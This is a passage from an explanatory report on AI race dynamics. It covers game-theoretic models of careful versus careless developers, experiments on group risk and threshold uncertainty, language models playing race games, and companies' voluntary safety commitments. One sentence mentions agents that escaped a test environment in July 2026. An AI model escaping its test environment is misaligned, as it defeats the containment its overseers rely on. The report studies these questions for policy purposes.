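Han and colleagues extend their short race to N teams. One careless team still beats any number of careful ones, and several careless teams split the prize. A careful team therefore earns something only if every rival is careful too.

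Whether care spreads depends, as before, on what each strategy earns on average when the number of careless rivals is equally likely to be anything from none to N − 1. Let the prize again be worth 1 per round. A careful team earns 1/N when it has no careless rivals and nothing otherwise. A careless team earns s(1 − p) when it is the only one, half of that with one careless rival, a third with two, and so on. Adding up these cases, care earns more when

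1/N > s(1 − p) × H_N, which means p > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s),

where H_N is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N. With two teams, H_N is 1.5 and the formula gives the earlier selection boundary, 1 − 1/(3s).

A team whose rivals are all careful earns 1/N by taking care and s(1 − p) by cheating, so it gains by cheating when p is below 1 − 1/(N × s). The table gives both boundaries for s = 1.5.

| Teams | Mutual care is an equilibrium above | Care spreads above |
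|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The welfare boundary stays at 0.33, so the dilemma zone grows with every extra team. The fraction of that zone where assurance alone could work shrinks from a quarter with two teams to 12% with five and 7% with ten. With more rivals, each careful team gets a smaller share of the reward, while a team that cheats alone still wins the whole prize.

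More rivals also make trust harder. At p = 0.9, a developer with one rival needs to be only 18% confident that the rival will take care. With four rivals, it needs to be about 87% confident that each will take care, assuming they decide independently.

In a long race, extra teams create a different problem because each gets a smaller share of the market but still pays the full cost of its precautions. If N teams share a market worth b per round and each pays c for precautions, careful teams earn more than careless ones only when p is above N × c / b, ignoring the chance of being found out. With a market worth 6 and precautions costing 1, that boundary is 0.33 for two teams and 0.83 for five.

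Simulated players may not follow the pattern as closely. In exploratory results from *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), where language models played AI races against each other, the effect of being ahead or behind did not change steadily as groups grew from three agents to five.

### When teams know how strong their rivals are

The teams in Han and colleagues' race are equally capable. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues give each of n teams a different capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a fixed safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

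Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Lowering its safety level by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. Against this, the team has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of µ/(e × n). Similar reasoning covers the other two cases:

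- If each team knows only its own capability, its safety level is that capability divided by e(n − 1) + 1.
- If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e.

A result above 1 means complete safety. Public knowledge can raise or lower the risk. Suppose two teams with maximum hostility have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.5. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that its rival is close behind and lowers its safety level to 0.1, which raises the chance to 90%. But if the second team's capability is only 0.4, public knowledge lets the leader take every precaution, and the chance falls from 20% to zero.

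Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster. The table uses the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* with hostility at its maximum.

| What teams know | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 | 2 teams, µ = 8 | 5 teams, µ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

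A larger µ means that ability matters more than cutting corners, and it makes every race safer. Extra teams usually make a race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when µ is large and teams know only their own capability. In the middle row, for example, five teams are slightly safer than two. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

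Less hostility always lowers the chance of disaster. With two teams, µ = 2 and public capabilities, halving hostility cuts that chance from 42% to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and merging teams. Merging would also reduce the number of competitors.

The most surprising result is that teams that don't know even their own capability always run the lowest risk. Public knowledge of capability is usually riskier than private knowledge, but it can be safer when hostility and µ are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge.

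### Adding luck to the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this model for two states but add luck. If k is a state's score, the first state wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 1, a state that drops every precaution while its equally able rival takes them all raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73%. At m = 6, the chance rises to 99.8%.

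States generally take more risk when the race is more decisive, because cutting corners gains them more. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness, m, is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. As m falls, luck matters more, so cutting corners is less tempting in a close race. Two rivals that know they are close therefore become careful quickly, while states that know only their own strength respond more slowly.

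It is hard to say which side of this line AI is on. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one and low when researchers still have to search for an approach that works. Building a larger version of a current model looks like iteration, while finding a way to make it reliably safe looks like search.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, hoping to discourage the United States from competing. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a rival that was only slightly ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built six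 nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases show how the mechanism might work but don't test it. South Africa's neighbours, for example, had little prospect of building a bomb whatever they knew.

Their model also covers races in which the loser's tests are dangerous too. Each state then takes the whole loss of speed from its own precautions but controls only part of the total risk. If both states contribute equally to safety, hostility is 0.9 and neither knows its own capability, each chooses a safety level 45% lower than when only the winner's precautions matter. The exception is a state that would have been completely safe with room to spare.

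According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a larger gap between rivals lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that an only moderately hostile state that is behind holds back a risky technology unless it catches up.

### When cheating takes time to notice

In these models, each side chooses its level of safety once. When companies can keep adjusting their speed, information can also show whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

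In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay to their pacing model. A company keeps each new system internal for a fixed time before deploying it, and the system earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed. A company that secretly starts racing can therefore build a lead before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but never catches up.

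The effect of the delay depends on which of the model's three regions the race is in. In the low-hazard region, pacing fails no matter how short the delay is. If the hazard rate is constant and in the middle region, pacing can last only if the delay is no longer than some maximum. In the high-hazard region, pacing can last with any delay, because neither company wants to race even if the other wouldn't notice.

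The longest delay that still allows pacing can be short. With the values used earlier (a = 2, b = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3), the middle region runs from a hazard rate of 0.5 to 1.0. At a hazard rate of 0.6, the maximum delay is 0.09 units of time, or just over ten months if the unit is a decade. At 0.9, it is 0.61 units, or about six years. If profits, danger and discounting all moved ten times as fast, the limits would be about one month and seven months. Companies near the lower edge of the region therefore need much faster monitoring than those near the upper edge.

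Even with a short delay, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so the companies still have to settle on pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the companies would gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to evaluators placed inside each company.

The model includes danger only from deployed systems, but the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 were still in a test environment. If hidden systems are dangerous too, a cheating company faces the danger sooner, which gives it less reason to cheat. But a disaster could also happen before outsiders knew the company had broken the agreement.

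### How far companies go before they stop

In the *Racing to Ruin* example, companies can't restart once they stop. A company whose rival never started would stop at a technology level of 1.9, and two active rivals would go no further than 3.5. Fudenberg and Koh show that every equilibrium falls within this range, as long as each company sees immediately when the other stops.

The ceiling also holds with more than two companies, because each one that stops knows the others will see it stop, and the last one still going will prefer to stop too. Extra rivals are therefore less of an obstacle here than in Han and colleagues' short race, where careful teams can't respond in time.

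The ceiling isn't necessarily safe. In the example, the hazard rate at the ceiling is 0.80. If the companies' market shares depended twice as strongly on who was ahead, the ceiling would rise to 4.7 and the hazard rate there to 1.3.

This result also depends on the danger ending when development ends. If existing systems remain dangerous, a company that already faces a high risk of disaster has less to lose by adding to it. It stops only when the growth rate of its profits falls below the growth of the hazard rate divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard rate. In the same example, profits grow at 0.8 and this ratio never exceeds 0.4, so there is no ceiling.

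Slow detection can also remove the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard rate is 1, a company's own progress raises its profit at rate 0.5, its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate 0.25, and the discount rate is 0.1. If the unit of time is a year, racing carries a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if companies take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. With faster detection, they always stop eventually, though each would like the other to stop first.

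### Trust and the temptation to wait for proof

The 15-year limit applies to companies that are certain their rival would stop if they did. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. Trust is then the probability a company gives to its rival being willing to stop. In the same example, with an average detection delay of two years, there are three levels of trust:

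- **Low trust, below about 9%:** both companies race forever in every equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- **Medium trust, between about 9% and 17%:** stopping together at once and racing forever are both equilibria.
- **High trust, above about 17%:** stopping together is still an equilibrium, and there is a limit on the chance that two willing companies race forever. At 50% trust, that chance is at most 4.4%.

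These levels are low because the danger is extreme. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, the companies would race forever whenever trust was below about 38%.

Faster detection does not always help. The next table shows what each option is worth, in years of current profit, to companies with about 8% trust. "Wait for proof" means racing until there is evidence that the rival has kept a promise to stop. "Stop first" means stopping while the rival is still racing.

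| Average detection delay | Stop together as agreed | Wait for proof | Stop first | Both race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With an average delay of three years, waiting for proof that a rival has stopped means racing in great danger for a long time, so a company does better to stop on the agreed date. When the delay falls below about 2.3 years, the wait is short enough that each company does better to wait, so neither stops and the agreement to stop at once fails. When it falls below about seven months, stopping first becomes better than racing forever, because a willing rival will soon notice and follow.

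A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if companies barely trust each other. This effect disappears when trust is high enough. It also depends on companies being unable to restart development once they stop. If a company could resume after finding that its rival had broken a promise, stopping on the agreed date would be less risky.

### Why the models disagree about transparency

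According to Armstrong and colleagues, knowing more about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, hidden progress makes restraint harder. Much of this disagreement comes from their differing on whether companies can respond to what they learn.

If each team chooses its safety level only once, learning that a rival is close makes cutting corners more rewarding. But if companies can keep adjusting their speed, a close rival can also retaliate or join a slowdown. Closeness has almost the opposite effect in the pacing model, where a leader with a small lead is easier to bring into an agreement than one far ahead.

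The models also differ in what becomes visible. In those by Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., it is how capable each side is before it chooses. In *Racing to Ruin*, it is whether a company has stopped. An inspector could report that a company had kept to an agreed limit without publishing how far it had got. That would provide much of the assurance while giving rivals less information about how close the race was.

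Most of the remaining difference comes from how much luck affects who wins and how much companies trust their rivals to stop. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous when a small lead almost guarantees victory, and faster detection can backfire when companies strongly doubt that their rivals would ever stop. The models with repeated decisions seem closer to reality for AI developers, who interact for years and can change course. These models give a fairly strong case for revealing whether companies keep agreements and a weaker one for revealing exactly who is ahead.

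### The most optimistic developer sets the pace

All of these models assume that everyone agrees on the danger. Real developers have to estimate it, and the lowest estimate can matter more than the average. This is the unilateralist's curse that Trout describes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that the curse leads well-meaning people to act more often than they should.

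Suppose five developers could each release the same system. It adds 1 to social welfare if it is safe and reduces social welfare by 9 if it causes a disaster, so releasing it is worthwhile only if the probability of disaster is below 10%. The true probability is 15%, and the developers estimate it at 6%, 12%, 15%, 18% and 24%. Their average estimate is correct and four of them hold back, but the developer with the estimate of 6% releases the system. That developer expects the release to add 0.4 to social welfare, but on average it reduces welfare by 0.5.

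More developers make such a mistake more likely. If estimates are independent and normally distributed around the truth with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a single developer would release this system 16% of the time. At least one developer would release it 58% of the time if there were five, and 82% of the time if there were ten.

Competition adds to the problem because when one team skips precautions, the others may do the same. In the short race with five teams and s = 1.5, a team whose rivals are all careful gains by skipping precautions if p is below 0.87. Suppose four teams correctly believe that p is 0.9, so each would take precautions if all the others did. The fifth believes that p is 0.8. It expects 0.3 from skipping precautions and 0.2 from taking them, so it skips them. The other four would now get nothing by being careful, so they skip precautions too. Each team's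 expected payoff falls from 0.2 to 0.03.

The same thing can happen in the pacing model if one company estimates the effective hazard at 0.3 and its rival estimates it at 0.9. At 0.3, the hazard is too low for any threat to hold the first company to an agreement. The rival would rather pace, but it does better by racing if the first company will never slow down. A rival that estimated the hazard above 1.0 would slow down alone, but it still could not stop the more optimistic company from racing ahead.

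*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, the "winner's curse", in which the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less. A developer could likewise treat its rivals' restraint as evidence that it has underestimated the danger, if they are holding back because of the danger and not because their systems aren't ready.

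Developers could also agree to follow the majority. In the example with five independent estimates, requiring three developers to approve would cut the chance of a harmful release from 58% to 3%. Requiring all five to approve would cut it further but block many good releases. If the true accident probability were 5%, at least one developer would object 58% of the time, while a majority would object only 3% of the time. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone and notes that people often mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Its defence is strongest when the alternative is to give everyone a veto, but a possible catastrophe from one mistake weakens it most.

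A majority rule works only if the developers' errors are largely independent and the outvoted developer obeys. A developer with a low estimate of the danger has the most to gain by ignoring the vote, so the rule may need outside enforcement even when all the others support it. Sharing test results could reduce the disagreement. If it halved the spread of the estimates, the chance that at least one of the five developers would release the harmful system would fall from 58% to 11%. Sharing would not help if the tests missed the danger, because all five would then make the same mistake.

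## Experiments on whether higher risk makes people more careful

Most of the models predict that developers take more care voluntarily once the accident probability is high enough. Researchers can test this by varying the risk that players face in an experiment. In the one experiment designed as an AI race, raising an already high risk made no difference. In experiments where a whole group stood to lose its money together, higher risk made groups much more careful, as long as they knew how much care was enough.

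### A race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited volunteers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also earned more points immediately: 2.4 if the rival moved safely and 2 if the rival did not, compared with 1 and 0.6 for the safe move. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

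A player's chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of unsafe rounds, as in Han and colleagues' model, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in this experiment. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. Losers kept their points from each round, and nobody's setback hurt anyone else.

The table shows what two players could expect to earn if they never varied their choice, and the share of unsafe moves that people made from the second round on. The predictions come from the evolutionary model of the same race, in which players imitate successful strategies. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports these predictions for its main setting.

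| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Predicted unsafe moves | Actual unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £1.22 | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.54 | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.14 | 1.9% | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main expectations before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and a person's attitude to risk to affect how often that person played unsafe. The data supported neither expectation. Unsafe play was almost identical at 60% and 90%, although the higher risk cut the earnings of two careless players by three quarters. In the 90% version, a winner who played unsafe in 56% of their moves had about an even chance of losing everything.

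Before the race, each person chose one of six gambles as a measure of their attitude to risk. The gambles ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70 points. The choice of gamble did not predict how people raced.

People did play unsafe somewhat more often at 10%, but this evidence is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing the other results, and the difference only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049 after correcting for several comparisons). The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the players at 10%, 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. In regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and risk attitude, the differences between the risk levels are not significant.

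Always playing unsafe at 90% would greatly lower a player's expected score, but a single unsafe move can raise it, as it could in the hundred-round race. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who makes one unsafe move wins outright with a 10% risk of a setback, and earns about 99 points on average. The high rate of unsafe play at 90% may therefore come partly from players trying to get half a step ahead, as well as from players who ignored the risk.

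The evolutionary model fits the human results better only when imitation is 200 times weaker than in its main setting and there is more random experimentation. With those changes, it no longer predicts a sudden switch to care at high risk. This suggests that real developers' odds of taking care would change gradually around a boundary between the zones rather than switch suddenly.

### Copying a rival and catching up

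After the two null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for what did predict unsafe moves. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. These findings are exploratory, so later experiments would need to test them.

The strongest predictor of an unsafe move was the rival's previous move. In a regression that includes the recent history of the race, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had made one. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either move, that raises the chance of an unsafe one to about 70%. People who started with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe moves later.

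Copying is only one explanation, since two players who both happen to favour unsafe moves could produce a similar pattern without reacting to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered regression partly accounts for this by giving each pair its own baseline. In that regression, the estimated effect of a rival's unsafe move on a player who had just played safe shrinks by more than half and narrowly misses statistical significance.

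The evidence on falling behind is more fragile, although the title of their paper uses the word "drives" to describe its effect on unsafe development. After a round in which both players had been safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance if the regression leaves out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. In a simpler regression that estimates one overall effect, position makes no clear difference.

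If players do copy their rivals' lapses, one lapse can spread through a race even when both players would have been willing to stay careful. A regulator would then gain more from catching the first lapse than later ones. But this experiment cannot establish that players copy each other, because it did not assign rivals' moves at random.

### When the whole group loses

Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, gave people a common target instead of a prize to compete for. Six players each received €40 and chose to contribute €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had not contributed. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%. The fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

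A fair share was €20. The next table compares that with contributing nothing.

| Chance of losing the money | Everyone gives €20 and keeps | Nobody gives, and each expects to keep | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |

Higher risk did make these groups more careful, but *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the 90% version, stresses that even at that risk, only about half the groups avoided the loss. For the groups at 10%, though, leaving the fund short was the better choice, like skipping a precaution in the innovation zone, because reaching the target would have left them €16 a head worse off on average.

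At 90% risk, the game is a coordination game. A player whose contribution completes the target keeps €20, while a player who gives nothing and so causes the group to fail keeps only €4 on average. Half the groups still missed the target, so a high risk and a shared interest in avoiding it were not enough by themselves.

Communication seems to help groups avoid a shared loss. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which software forced three players to give the maximum for three rounds and three others to give nothing, which left the second three richer. When players then chose for themselves without communicating, the richer ones kept giving less. When players could make non-binding announcements of what they meant to give, the richer ones offered to make up the difference,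 the poorer ones believed them, and groups avoided the loss much more often.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

In Milinski's experiment, players knew exactly how much their group needed to contribute. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when players don't know the threshold. The experiment put 400 students into groups of ten and let each student buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each group member €0.05, but if the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

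| What the students knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm it. The difference comes from how much a single chip changes the chance of the loss. When the threshold is 150 and everyone buys 15 chips, a student who drops one expensive chip saves €1 but brings on the €15 loss, so everyone has a reason to buy their full share. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip beyond the first 100 lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. An expensive chip still costs €1, but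 that reduction is worth just €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the €0.05 payment, and €2 to the ten students together. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain if all the students bought the expensive chips but no one gains by buying them alone.

Uncertainty about the threshold also made pledges less reliable. With a known threshold, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and in each of the two groups that failed, one student had broken a pledge. When only the threshold was uncertain, the average pledge was slightly higher, at 15.8 chips, but students bought fewer than eight on average, and 82% bought fewer than they had pledged. So students generally kept their pledges only when doing so was in their own interest. As in the AI race, people's attitudes to risk had no visible influence.

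Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, asked how much uncertainty is too much. With the payoffs above, if the threshold lies somewhere in a range w chips wide, an extra chip within that range is worth

15/w + 0.05

euros to its buyer, which exceeds its €1 cost only if w is below about 16. The results, as Hurlstone and colleagues report them, fall on both sides of that line. With a range of 10 chips, where a chip is worth €1.55 to the buyer, 40% of groups avoided the loss. With a range of 20, where it is worth €0.80, none did. Wider ranges did no better.

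This matters for AI because the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model know exactly how far they can go without danger, whereas real developers can only estimate it. Developers may not even know how likely each possible threshold is, and *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation suffered most when players lacked this information. A larger loss makes up for some of this uncertainty. If the loss in the chip game were €150 instead of €15, students would have reason to buy the extra chip with a range of up to about 158. But a larger loss has this effect only if the decision-maker bears it, and a company can lose only what it has.

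A precise warning may improve cooperation even when it comes late. Hurlstone and colleagues gave 40 groups of six players ten rounds to avoid a loss. In some groups, players learned halfway through that the threshold lay within a narrower range than they had thought. Cooperation improved when the warning placed the threshold within 10% of its expected value, but not reliably enough to prevent the loss. A warning accurate to within 30% did not improve cooperation. For AI developers, a comparable warning would be tests showing that a dangerous capability was approaching, and these results suggest the tests would have to be rather precise.

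### Why risk mattered in one game and not the other

The race and the target game differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. One is how the tested risks compare with the level at which care pays off. In Milinski's target game, reaching the target pays only if the risk is above 50%, and the three versions lie below, at and above that point. In the race, two players who are always safe earn more than two who are always unsafe once the maximum risk passes about 13%. Both risks in the preregistered comparison, 60% and 90%, are above that threshold. Only the comparison with 10% crosses it, and a small difference did appear there. The two experiments may therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest.

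The rewards also differ, because a careful racer with a careless rival loses the prize, while contributors to a common fund have no prize to lose. The racers' risk was also private, so one player's choice to take a chance or hold back did not change the danger to anyone else. In the target game, one person's restraint helped to save everyone's money.

The risk also builds up differently. In the target game with a known threshold, even a small shortfall brings the full risk. In the race, each unsafe move adds to the risk, by 10 percentage points if the maximum is 90% and the race lasts nine rounds. In the groups that didn't know the threshold, each chip short of 200 added one percentage point, so the loss was certain at 100 chips short. People in both settings took risks that led to large total losses.

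An AI race combines a prize for being first, a loss that everyone shares and an unknown threshold. None of these experiments has all three. The prize and the unknown threshold both made it harder for people to stay careful, so without some outside help, developers probably won't respond to risk as strongly as the players in Milinski's game did.

### Language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse* also had seven language models play the same race as the volunteers. Over the first five rounds, the models' share of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did, playing unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk. People's behaviour covered nearly the whole range, but each model's stayed within a narrow part of it.

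Small changes to the instructions often affected play as much as the game itself did. Telling a model that its company's executive was bold rather than cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In a separate check, one small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A model's moves can therefore look sensible even if it has not understood the race.

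Other studies found similar differences between models. *GT-HarmBench* tested 15 models in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios. On average, they chose the socially best action 47% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas and 57% in stag hunts. The incentives would suggest a much larger gap, because a player gains by cooperating with a cooperative partner only in a stag hunt. GPT-5.2 did better in prisoner's dilemmas (59%) than in stag hunts (31%). Models can also fail to respond to incentives at all. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which tests language models in Milinski's game, cites an experiment in which contributions to a common fund could stay the same even when the fund returned nothing.

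Adding a regulator does not make the results more consistent. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play a developer, a regulator and a user. If the user adopted the product, safe development reduced the developer's payoff by 0.5, and a strict regulator's fine reduced an unsafe developer's payoff by 1.5. A developer maximizing its payoff would therefore comply if it thought the chance of a strict regulator was above one third. When users could base their trust on the regulator's reputation, GPT-4o's players became more trusting and compliant in a single round, while Mistral's stopped trusting and complying. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators became less cooperative, while Mistral's became less cooperative early on and then recovered.

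*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let models choose whether to join an institution whose members could pay to enforce contributions to a common fund. Models trained to reason at length tended to free-ride on the others. This is a reason not to assume that more capable players will cooperate better, but it comes from one game and from models that have since been superseded.

Researchers can use these studies to see how AI agents might behave if companies let them make such decisions, and to try out a design cheaply before testing it on people. The results don't show what a company's executives would do. A result that changes with the model or with a sentence in the prompt reflects the software more than the incentives in an AI race.

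### From volunteers to companies

Experiments with people also have limits. The volunteers were 28 years old on average, played once for a prize of £2, could not talk to each other and faced no customers, employees or regulators. A company can hire analysts to estimate how much a risk would harm it, so companies may respond to the difference between a 60% and a 90% risk even though the volunteers did not. On the other hand, the volunteers had to pass a test on the rules and saw their exact risk on the screen, while no AI developer has such a reliable estimate.

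The threshold results probably generalize best. Theory predicted them in advance, and the arithmetic behind them applies to anyone who compares the cost of a precaution with what it saves. The percentages do not generalize, because they depend on the price of the chips and the size of the loss.

Executives also decide on behalf of others, which may make them less cooperative. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, six people playing for themselves reached a shared target in 60% of first games, while six people representing small groups that watched them reached it in only 33% and contributed less. The difference in contributions disappeared in the second and third games, so practice may remove it, but developers cannot practise on a catastrophe that happens only once.

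## What AI companies have done under voluntary commitments

AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023. Hardly any carry a penalty for breaking them, so the companies' record is a rough test of whether they keep such promises without enforcement. That record covers only a few companies over three years, and much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

### The White House commitments of 2023

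In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights from theft and publish what their models could and could not do. The White House created no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence on each item in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-item pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

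The average company had public evidence for 53% of the items. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table shows how much the results varied between promises.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 100% |
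| Make AI-generated audio and images traceable | 92% |
| Share safety information with other companies | 56% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share safety information with governments | 13% |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0% |

The 92% is flattering, because companies that made no audio or images got full marks automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but with those scores it could not be above 21%.)

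The pattern roughly fits what the companies stood to gain. Reporting what a model can do also advertises it, whereas customers rarely see how well a company guards the model's weights. But a low score can also mean that a company didn't disclose what it had done. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of security could help someone steal the weights. Wang and colleagues respond that at least one company had published something on each security item, so the others could probably have said more.

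A more serious limitation is that the study can't show what the companies would have done without the promises. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, those companies were already doing some of what they promised.

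### What the safety frameworks promise

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments went further than the White House text because they included a point at which a company would stop, but each company chose that point and judged for itself whether it had reached it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025.

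The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The current version, 3.4 (July 2026), no longer contains that promise in unconditional form.

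### What happens if a rival is less careful

Both frameworks now cover what the company may do if its competitors take fewer precautions. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than that developer.

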